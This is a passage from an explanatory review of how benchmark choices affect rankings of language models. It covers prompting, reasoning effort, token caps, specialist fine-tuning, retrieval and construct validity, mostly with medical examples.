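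The results by question type show the same pattern. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 93.3% on the diagnosis calculations, while the tuned version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, scored 68.3%. The small Qwen model scored 10% on the dosage questions. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, which a model can guess by luck in 20 varied attempts much more easily than it can guess a dose.

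Answer extraction also differed: a small language model searched the base models' replies for an answer, while the tuned models had to reply in a set data format, and a program repaired minor formatting errors. Munjal and colleagues chose these methods to give base models a good chance, and they left using the same sampling for tuned models to future work.

Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical base scores in six of the seven question types. The zero-shot base scores for Qwen3 8B match, in all seven types, the scores for the base version of Qwen3 0.6B with one solved example. Qwen3 8B is one of only two models in the table whose tuned version scored higher than its base version, so that result may not be real. Of the five pairs whose zero-shot scores show no such match, the base model still leads in four.

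Munjal and colleagues found a larger gap on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The tuned Llama 3 70B scored 58.2% with no examples, against 90.8% for its base version. The tuned model reached 91.5% with eight solved examples, so it could do the arithmetic, and its low zero-shot score must come mostly from the prompt or the form of its answers.

The choice of grader also affected the gap between tuned and base models. On 500 harder maths problems, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 78.0% and its base version 88.8%. When the researchers marked the answers with MathVerify, a program for checking mathematical answers, the scores were 84.4% and 85.2%, which reduced the gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. Neither grader was reliable. MathVerify rejected one correct fraction because the model had typeset it in a different style, and both graders rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)".

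The study shows that base models can often produce a correct answer in at least one of many attempts, which an ordinary zero-shot ranking would miss. It doesn't show that they would rank higher if both kinds of model had one attempt each, or 20 attempts of the same kind.

### What reasoning training adds

Warner and colleagues compared models that come in both an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version. The table gives win rates on the checkable sets in Medmarks and the estimated cost of running each version.

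| Model | Win rate, instruction-tuned | Win rate, reasoning | Cost, instruction-tuned | Cost, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.569 | 0.589 | $37 | $155 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.532 | 0.559 | $29 | $58 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.456 | 0.507 | $19 | $164 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.476 | 0.481 | $25 | $15 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.444 | 0.438 | $18 | $9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.374 | $13 | $9 |

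The reasoning versions of Qwen and Olmo are clearly better. Warner and colleagues found that the Ministral reasoning models did worse than their instruction-tuned counterparts on almost all datasets, though the 14B reasoning model has a slightly higher overall win rate. They couldn't tell why, but suggest that the reasoning training may have erased some knowledge or been too short.

Another possibility is that the Ministral reasoning versions wrote out little reasoning in these tests, perhaps because the prompt didn't trigger it. Reasoning normally makes replies longer and therefore more expensive, but these versions cost less to run than the instruction-tuned ones. The cost estimates are rough, but checking the lengths of the replies would settle the question.

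OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner test because the user can set the reasoning effort without changing the model. The win rate of gpt-oss 120b rises from 0.552 at low effort to 0.577 at medium and 0.587 at high, and that of gpt-oss 20b rises from 0.482 to 0.520 to 0.536. The gains held on nearly every dataset, though PubMedQA was an exception. Running the 120b model at high effort cost about $78, seven times as much as at medium.

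Extra reasoning effort helps less when a model already gets nearly everything right. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of GPT-5 on 260 ophthalmology exam questions with zero-shot prompts. The full model scored 95.0% at low effort and 96.5% at high effort, a difference of four questions. GPT-5-nano, the smallest, rose from 77.3% at low effort to 83.1% at high effort, still below the 86.5% scored by GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training.

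More reasoning may also fail to help when the difficulty isn't in the reasoning. For example, a model that doesn't see the abnormality in a scan probably can't find it by thinking longer. On *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), where models diagnose from medical images, GPT-5 scored 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

### Token limits

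Testers cap the length of replies to control cost. A reasoning model writes its answer last, so if it reaches the cap it usually gets no credit, even if its reasoning was good. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4 scored 78.9% on a set of basic maths problems, with replies averaging about 380 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with replies averaging about 6,070 tokens, and 53.5% under a cap of 1,024 tokens.

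The cap can therefore decide which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on three question sets with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. These are the leaders on 198 science questions from GPQA:

| Cap in tokens | Best model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Llama 3 8B (21.2%) | Llama 3.3 70B (13.6%) |
| 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B (40.9%) | gpt-oss 20b (27.8%) |
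| 4,096 | gpt-oss 20b (51.0%) | Llama 3.3 70B (50.0%) |

The smallest model scores highest at 512 tokens, but still below the 25% expected from guessing, so the ranking at that limit mostly reflects which models finish quickly. The final one-point gap is far too small to be meaningful. Qwen3 32B, the fourth model, was still cut off on 59.7% of the questions at 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

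Leaving out unfinished replies can change the ranking, but doesn't necessarily make it fairer. On 500 competition maths problems at the highest token cap, gpt-oss 20b had the best score overall, but Qwen3 32B was best on the problems that all four models finished, which tend to be easier. Guedes de Souza and Panisson point out that it is legitimate to measure either the ability to answer given enough tokens or the ability to answer within a budget.

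They also report that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the token cap rose, and attribute this to overthinking. Their design makes that doubtful, because a cap only cuts a reply off and doesn't tell the model to think longer. At temperature zero, a reply that finished within 1,024 tokens should be the same under a cap of 4,096. The changes more likely come from small differences between runs on the server.

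*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by generating one long reply per question and cutting it at different lengths. Accuracy still fell at very different rates across the six reasoning models tested, and models that wrote concisely lost less accuracy.

Even a high token cap can cut off some models' replies. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a cap of 32,768 tokens and found that it cut off under 1% of replies on one maths set, but 7% to 11% of the reasoning models' replies on harder competition problems. In Medmarks, seven of the 61 models hit the cap of 32,000 tokens in about 1% or more of evaluations. MiroThinker 1.5 30B was the most affected, followed by DASD 30B, at 8%. DASD 30B's win rate (0.408) is lower than DASD 4B's (0.453), and the cap may explain part of the difference.

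A tester can find a suitable token cap by raising it until the scores stop changing. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), going from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, going from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.5% of 1,319 answers unchanged. The higher cap added only about three tokens to the average reply, because most replies ended well before it. The test has to include the model that writes the most, on the hardest question set.

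### Default settings, equal tokens or best settings

Medmarks ran the closed models at their default settings, which suits readers who will use the models that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed fourth on the checkable sets with thinking off, but this result is little help in predicting its rank with thinking on. A developer can also change the ranking by changing a default setting.

Equal token budgets are hard to arrange, though they seem fairer. Models split text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens hold more text for one model than for another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* warns that asking for a certain amount of reasoning in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will comply, and a hard cap penalizes models trained to write at length. Comparing models at equal budgets suits an application that needs a reply within a fixed time or price.

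Using the same value of other settings for every model can cause similar trouble. At temperature zero, a DeepSeek reasoning model got only 38% to 44% of 100 school arithmetic questions right across three prompt formats. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes the low score to the temperature, since the model's public results come from runs at 0.6.

Running every model at its best settings comes closest to measuring what the models can do, but as with tuned prompts, the tester has to find those settings on separate questions. The highest reasoning effort isn't always best, and it can cost several times as much for a small gain.

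A ranking can serve all these purposes if it lists each effort level as a separate entry with its accuracy and cost, as Medmarks does for gpt-oss. Antaki and colleagues did this for GPT-5 and looked for settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and cost. They recommend GPT-5-mini at low effort as the best cheap option. It scored 92.7%, matching OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 at high effort.

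## How would the ranking change if models could be fine-tuned or given documents?

A zero-shot score measures how a model performed with one prompt and one group of settings. The model might do better with another prompt, a search tool or further training. Researchers call the difference between its test score and the score it could reach with such help the elicitation gap. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different kinds of prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs) can expose different fractions of a model's behaviour.

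The gap between a model's score in a simple setup and in the best one can be large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using a simple scaffold, which is the program that feeds a model its prompts and runs its tools. With the best public scaffold, the same model scored 62.2%. The full gap is at least 29 points, since someone might still build a better scaffold. Some of the gain comes from fitting the scaffold to the test, because the best scaffolds often include prompts written for that benchmark.

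A gap of the same size for every model would leave a ranking unchanged. Model A stays ahead of model B as long as

A's zero-shot lead > B's elicitation gap − A's elicitation gap

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and an elaborate prompt with many constraints. GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97% respectively, and GPT-5 scored 97%, 99% and 97%. GPT-5 led by nine points with the plain question and by two when each model had its best prompt, but they tied with the elaborate one. On the full set of 1,317 problems, the elaborate prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 2.4 points compared with the step-by-step request. Leads tend to be smaller on easy tests because the top models already score near the maximum.

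Tools also help some models more than others. When Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code tool for medical calculations, MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B improved a lot, while the gpt-oss models barely changed.

### Specialist models and their general-purpose relatives

Training on material from one field is the most expensive way to close the gap, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth it. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used careful prompting to get GPT-4 past 90% on MedQA, ahead of Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2. Their method was far from zero-shot, since it included similar solved questions from the training set in the prompt and combined several answers to each question. In finance, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found the same year that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on several tasks, although Bloomberg had trained its model partly on financial documents.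 These studies compare models from different companies, so they can't isolate the effect of specialist training. A better test compares a specialist with the general model its developers started from.

Medmarks includes several such pairs. These are their win rates on the checkable sets and the estimated cost of running them:

| Specialist and its general relative | Win rate, specialist | Win rate, general | Cost, specialist | Cost, general |
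|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 | $49 | $6 |
| MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 | $81 | $13 |
| AntAngelMed 100B and Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 | $138 | $35 |
| Baichuan M2 32B and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.552 | 0.500 | $94 | $11 |
| Baichuan M3 235B and Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 | $482 | $806 |

Four of the five specialists lead. The AntAngelMed result is less certain because a smaller table in the paper gives AntAngelMed 0.489 and Ling Flash 0.487, which would make them practically equal. The paper's text and full ranking both give the larger gap.

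Longer replies may also explain the specialists' leads. The four specialists that are ahead cost four to nine times as much to run as models of the same size, probably because they write much more. Baichuan M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct is not, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of medical training from that of reasoning training. In the same ranking, reasoning training alone raised Qwen3 30B's score by 0.027 and Olmo 3.1 32B's by 0.051, about as much as the specialists' leads. In the MedGemma pairs, the specialists also ran at temperature 0 and the general models at 1.0.

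Baichuan M3 and Qwen3 235B Thinking are a fairer comparison because both are reasoning models. Baichuan M3, the specialist, has no lead on the checkable sets but leads on the judged sets, 0.568 to 0.516. It also seems to have lost the ability to use tools. With a calculator available, it failed 77 calculations that it had got right without one, and in 96% of those cases it never called the tool.

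Buskila (2026) removed most of these differences in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. He ran Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, three times each, with the same temperature and prompt. Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%, a gain of 6.8 points before rounding. Only MedGemma was right on 231 questions and only Gemma on 144, a split that would almost never occur by chance. Longer working is unlikely to explain the gain, because the prompt required only an answer letter in a fixed format.

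This is the best evidence here that medical training helps, though it comes from one pair of small models, both compressed to 4 bits, on one test. Buskila couldn't rule out that the models had seen MedQA questions in training, but saw no reason to think that either had an advantage. MedGemma may have had one, since medical text is more likely to contain medical exam questions.

Other tests found little or no benefit from medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 534 questions from exams in which French medical students assess a research article. A question has 2.6 correct options on average, and a model gets full credit only for choosing exactly the right set. With the whole article in the prompt, MedGemma 27B got 28% and its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, got 27%. II-Medical-8B scored 13%, significantly below the 19% of its general counterpart,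 Qwen3 8B. Letting Qwen3 8B write out its reasoning before answering raised its score from 19% to 35%, a larger change than medical training made to any model in the study.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version with further medical training. When choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, too close to tell which is better. When judging whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. Random guessing would score 50% on this task.

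Of the 368 questions that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were words, such as "tablet" and "addiction", that it called jargon and the answer key did not. Keng and Sun then used 1,200 labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each of the model's internal components, without changing its knowledge. This raised its score to 56.1%, so some of its deficit came from how its knowledge was elicited.

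The answer key for this task is questionable, which weakens the result. All the words came from a dataset in which experts had marked terms that readers with limited schooling would find difficult. Keng and Sun relabelled 2,095 entries as ordinary words because their medical definitions resembled everyday ones in a dictionary. The medical model's answers may therefore have matched the original experts' judgments. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that medical text isn't the only difference between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

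Medical training seems to help most when a small model has to recall medical facts without assistance. The evidence that it helps is much weaker for large reasoning models and for tasks where the prompt contains the facts.

### What documents do to the ranking

If specialist training mainly adds stored facts, giving every model the relevant documents should shrink the specialist's lead. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this on 81 meta-analyses, papers that combine the results of earlier studies. The model had to write each paper's conclusion, and three LLM judges compared it with the real one on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the model saw only the title and worked through questions it posed to itself. In another, it also had the abstracts of all the studies the paper combined.

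MedGemma 27B led Gemma 27B by 0.40 without the abstracts and by 0.14 with them, and the smaller lead was not quite significant. Medical annotators who scored 20 of the papers saw a similar drop, from 0.43 to 0.15, though neither lead was significant. The lead shrank less when a search program had to find the abstracts among 25,000, to 0.31 with five results per search and 0.15 with ten.

The abstracts changed the distances between the seven models more than their order:

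| Model | Title only | All the right abstracts | Falsified abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 1.50 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 1.30 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

The title-only figures come from a single direct prompt, without the self-questioning. The ranking is almost the same in the first two columns, but the gap between second and last place falls from 0.70 to 0.24. A buyer whose system will always supply the right documents therefore has less reason to pay for a model near the top.

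For the last column, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote conclusions that followed the false evidence and scored lower than they had with no evidence. The task was to summarise the studies provided, so the models did what was asked. But a hospital that gives a model outdated guidelines should expect outdated answers, and choosing a higher-ranked model is unlikely to prevent that.

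Documents may not help at all on exam questions. Buskila also gave his two models up to three passages per question, drawn from the written explanations in another medical question set. Gemma rose from 46.4% to 47.3% and MedGemma fell from 53.3% to 51.4%, but neither change was significant. Gemma got 156 questions right only with the passages and 145 right only without them, so the passages helped it about as often as they hurt.

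Buskila suggests several reasons. The exam questions depend more on combining findings than on looking up a fact, the explanations are not an authoritative source, and a small model may not use three passages well while solving the problem. MedGemma may also have already learned much of the material in training.

Retrieval can do real damage in other fields. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Select to Know*, tried several ways of improving Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA, on questions from China's national judicial exam and on Chinese finance questions. These are average accuracies over five answers to each question:

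| Method | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.5% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Five solved examples | 33.8% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Retrieved passages | 34.2% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.4% | 15.3% | 23.1% |
| He and colleagues' method | 38.6% | 26.2% | 25.8% |

Retrieval by keyword search cut the legal score by more than half. He et al. warn that searches can return irrelevant or conflicting passages that mislead the model.

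The paper's own fine-tuning method needs no solved exam questions. A language model writes questions about textbooks, regulations or news from the field. The model being trained then answers each question with and without the source text. For each piece of the training answer, the program uses whichever version the model is more confident in. Training gives more weight to words that the model is unsure of. A final stage rewards correct answers to harder, multi-step questions.

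The gains probably don't come only from added knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, got 67.5% on MedQA in the study of small and large models described earlier, about twice Qwen's zero-shot score here. Qwen may therefore have lost many points because of the prompt or the scoring. The final stage of training rewards the model for keeping to a set format, which would recover some of those points.

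### Training on the test's own task

Fine-tuning on solved questions from the task itself can reverse a ranking. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) studied SQuAD 2.0, which tests models on questions about a Wikipedia passage. About half of their 10,000 test questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should decline those. Answers to the rest are scored by exact match. The researchers fine-tuned three open models for one pass over 87,000 separate examples and compared them with two leading closed models, tested zero-shot with a prompt chosen by an automatic optimiser.

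| Model | Zero-shot score | Place | Score after the open models' training | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 1 | 86.7% (no training) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 2 | 85.2% (no training) | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3% | 4 | 87.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 5 | 90.9% | 2 |

Training moved Llama 3 8B from last place to second and changed the zero-shot order of the open models. Llama started 9.4 points behind gpt-oss-20b but gained 34.1 points, against 21.2 for gpt-oss-20b, and finished 3.5 points ahead.

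Much of the gain came from learning when not to answer. Llama 3 8B answered 51% of the questions it should have declined before training, and 12% after. Based on the published counts, correct refusals account for 52% of the extra marks for Llama 3.3 70B, 58% for Llama 3 8B and 80% for gpt-oss-20b.

The rest came from matching the reference answers, which can mean knowing more or copying their style. In one example, the references describe a round trip through all the sites in Milan with a total length of at most 10 km, and a reply that describes the same trip in a different word order scores zero. A model that has seen thousands of reference answers learns to copy a phrase from the passage, as the reference writers usually did.

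To see how much the wording mattered, Sekharan and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, judge whether the closed models' mismatched answers meant the same as a reference. With partial credit for these answers, Claude rose from 85.2 to 92.8 and Gemini from 86.7 to 91.7, which put Claude ahead.

They didn't run this check on the tuned models, but their counts limit what it could have found. Even with full credit for every answerable question it missed, Llama 3.3 70B would reach only 97.3. Its nine-point lead over Claude would shrink to between 1.4 and 4.5 points, so at least half of the lead comes from the wording of the answers. Llama 3 8B, which leads Claude by 5.7 points, could end up anywhere from 1.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead.

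The refusals are also hard to interpret. When GPT-6 Luna saw only the passage, the question and the reply, it accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to supposedly unanswerable questions. The labels may be wrong, in which case the tuned models partly learned the dataset's mistakes. But the questions were written to look answerable, so GPT-6 Luna may have made the same mistake as Claude and Gemini. Only a human check could show which explanation is right.

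SQuAD 2.0 covers general topics and supplies the passage, so the result may not carry over to a medical or legal test that depends on stored knowledge. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), training Latxa 70B to rate other models' replies slightly improved its ratings of conciseness and readability but generally worsened its ratings of other qualities, including factual accuracy. This suggests that tuning improves style more easily than substance. The study also found a large zero-shot model preferable to one tuned on data from a different domain.

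Evidence from medical images suggests that even light training can make up for a lack of specialist training. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 models that handle both images and text. They adapted models by training either a small classifier on top or a small set of added weights, leaving most of the model unchanged.

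Without adaptation, the specialists led by 0.04 in diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.07 in answering questions about images. Chance could explain the lead in diagnosis. The adapted general models beat the unadapted specialists by 0.18 and 0.09 on the same tasks. Only the general models were adapted, so this comparison can help a buyer choose between a ready-made specialist and a general model to adapt, but it can't show which kind of model learns better. When Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds for types of image that the specialists had seen little of, the general models led by 0.05, which chance could explain, and by 0.06. Their main comparisons don't include adapting both kinds for images familiar to the specialists, which is the case most favourable to specialists.

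"Light" training needs little computing, but labelling the data can still be a lot of work. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 223,414 training images, adaptation raised the general models' average in diagnosis from 50.4%, the level of chance, to 84.5%, close to the best specialist. On PAPILA, a set of eye images with only 364 for training, the adapted general models averaged 77.9%, against 75.9% for the best unadapted specialist, but that lead means little because the test set has only 56 images.

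### When a lower-ranked model is the better choice

A lower-ranked model can be the better choice when the task is narrow and stable, the user has many labelled examples, and the answers have to follow a set form. All three conditions hold for the reading test on which Llama 3 8B beat Claude and Gemini. Identifying laws that French courts rely on without citing them is a similar case, since the legal model that scored near chance zero-shot became the best in that study after training.

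Other narrow tasks show the same pattern. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) found that a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B marked essays about as well as GPT-5-mini and far better than the same model did zero-shot. With an open model, a school or hospital can also keep its records on its own machines and may pay less per answer.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile often depends on how much work the labels take. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) trained GPT-4.1-mini to rank candidates and improved its agreement with the correct order by 34.9% over the same model used zero-shot. Most of the gain came from the first 20,000 labels, with little more from increasing to 50,000. If an expert needs a minute for each label, 20,000 labels take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. That may be reasonable for a company that handles the same kind of request every day, but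 not for a clinic with a few hundred varied questions a month.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse zero-shot than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, mainly because GPT-5.4's interface didn't give the researchers the answer probabilities their scoring method needed.

A buyer who plans to fine-tune an open model is safer training several on the same labelled examples than choosing the one with the best zero-shot score. The trained models should be compared on held-out questions with a paired test. The comparison should also include the best closed model, given a well-chosen prompt and, if the final system will search documents, the documents its search actually returns.

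If the facts change often, as tax rules do, documents are easier to update than a model's weights. Fine-tuning can still teach the model the form of the answer, while the documents supply the current rules.

A tuned or specialist model can also lose its advantage when a new general model comes out. Baichuan M2 beat the general model it was built on by 0.052 on the checkable half of Medmarks. But Qwen3 30B Thinking, a newer general model of about the same size, scored slightly higher than Baichuan M2 without special medical training.

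## Does a high score mean that a model is useful in the domain?

A clinic that picks the model with the highest MedQA score assumes that a model good at answering exam questions will also be good at helping patients. This assumption is reasonable for doctors because those who pass the exam have also spent years examining patients, but a model can pass without that experience.

### Construct validity and its parts

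Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In MedQA, the task is choosing one of four options and the metric is accuracy. The phenomenon could be medical knowledge or the ability to diagnose patients, and a high score is much better evidence of the first than of the second.

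Content validity is how well a test covers the tasks in its domain. A medical test made up only of diagnosis questions leaves out explaining a dose to a patient, and a legal test drawn from bar exams leaves out working through a client's disordered papers. Some questions are hard to include. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a report on how AI platforms answer American voters, lists "Where is my polling place?" among the questions people now ask. The answer depends on the voter's address, so no single reference answer fits.

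Convergent validity means that two tests of the same ability give similar results. The two halves of Medmarks are both meant to test medical ability but rank the models quite differently, so their convergent validity is weak. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If a medical ranking resembles a legal ranking as closely as it resembles another medical ranking, it probably reflects general ability.

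Criterion validity is agreement between a score and an outcome that matters in itself, such as whether patients with a suspected infection get the right treatment, or whether a court accepts the documents a lawyer drafted with the model. Buyers care about this kind of validity most, but it is the hardest to establish because somebody has to measure the outcome.

### What 445 benchmarks had in common

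Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded these papers.

About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took items from human exams and other existing sources. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

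Reviewers who coded the same paper were not very consistent (their agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review left out benchmarks published in medical or legal journals, where authors may take more care to link their work to practice.

An exam can be a valid test of the material it covers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school arithmetic. Readers go wrong when they take the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, MedQA could be a sound test of the medicine covered in exams but a poor guide to a model's usefulness on a ward.

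### Estimating validity from correlations

Testers can check convergent and discriminant validity without observing a single patient, because both show up in the correlations between scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains the standard model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores on several tests, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L holds the weight of each ability in each test, and e is error. A valid medical test should have a clearly positive weight on the same hidden ability as other medical tests, and a legal test should have a smaller weight on that ability.

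When researchers fit this model to language models' scores, they find that nearly all the tests correlate. Kearns describes a study of 591 open models in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In another study, of 29 models, the broadest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a factor labelled "comprehension" may largely measure size.

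An invented example shows how much size can hide. Suppose a medical exam and a test of clinical notes have a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

The two tests look like good substitutes for each other when all models are compared. But hospitals often have to choose among models of the same size, and within such a group a model's score on one test is little help in predicting its score on the other.

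In Kearns's statistical model, a language model's size influences its hidden abilities, which determine its scores, with some error. This model fitted results from a large public ranking of open models better than the standard model did, and it removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than a rival method that uses size but ignores measurement error.

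The data covered general reasoning tasks, so the thesis doesn't show whether any medical or legal test is valid. Kearns also warns that language models are an unusual population for such statistics, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing. Correlations between tests also can't rule out a shared flaw. For example, scores on two multiple-choice exams will correlate partly because ruling out options helps on both.

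### Gathering information over several steps

The exam question about the man back from Cancun includes his trip, his unprotected sex and his urine results. In practice, a clinician would have to ask about the trip and the sex, and order the urine test. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) test whether models can gather information this way. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. One begins with only the information that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on his lung scans and a high share of red cells in his blood.

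The model or physician can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published case didn't include a test, but this reply was a clue that the request was off track, so the gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result instead. A third model judges the final diagnosis, and the system adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

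Nori and colleagues tested each model alone with a minimal prompt, and inside MAI-DxO, a program that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor proposes diagnoses, another argues against them, and a third vetoes expensive tests of little value. The last column below is the cost per case divided by the accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
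| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 | about $14,800 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | about $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 | about $3,000 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

A model can't order anything in a multiple-choice exam, so one could not have shown that o3 working alone has a bill nearly three times GPT-4o's. The panel program cut o3's bill by more than two-thirds without losing accuracy.

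The physicians who scored 20% were generalists, and hospitals usually send such cases to specialists. Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The study did not include specialist teams, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would have fared better.

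A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. The choice of model therefore still matters a great deal, even inside a well-designed program.

### People working with the model

In Microsoft's test, the patient is a program that answers every clear question accurately. Real patients forget things, leave out what embarrasses them and don't know which details matter. The man back from Cancun might type only that it hurts to urinate, and a chatbot could then reasonably suggest an ordinary bladder infection. A rough formula for someone who consults a chatbot is

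chance of a good result = chance that the user gives the key facts × chance that the model is right given those facts × chance that the user follows the right advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but it rarely asks for more, so users supply the key facts only 70% of the time. Model B is right 85% of the time when it has all the facts, but it asks good follow-up questions, so users supply them 90% of the time. If users follow right advice 80% of the time with either model, A gives a good result in 53% of cases and B in 61%. An exam measures only how often a model is right when it has all the facts, so A would score ten points higher even though B gives good results more often.

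The first and last terms depend on the user as well as the model. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. It warns that people with limited health literacy may receive systematically worse advice. It also argues that doctors learn some skills, including taking a patient's history, from supervisors who never write them down, so models can't learn these skills from text.

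Measuring the effect on users takes at least three scores: the model alone, the person alone, and the person with the model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study in China that collected all three. The researchers ran four models on cases of 40 rare diseases and picked one. Then 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same cases unaided, and again after reading the model's first choice and five alternatives. The researchers warned the physicians that the suggestions might be wrong.

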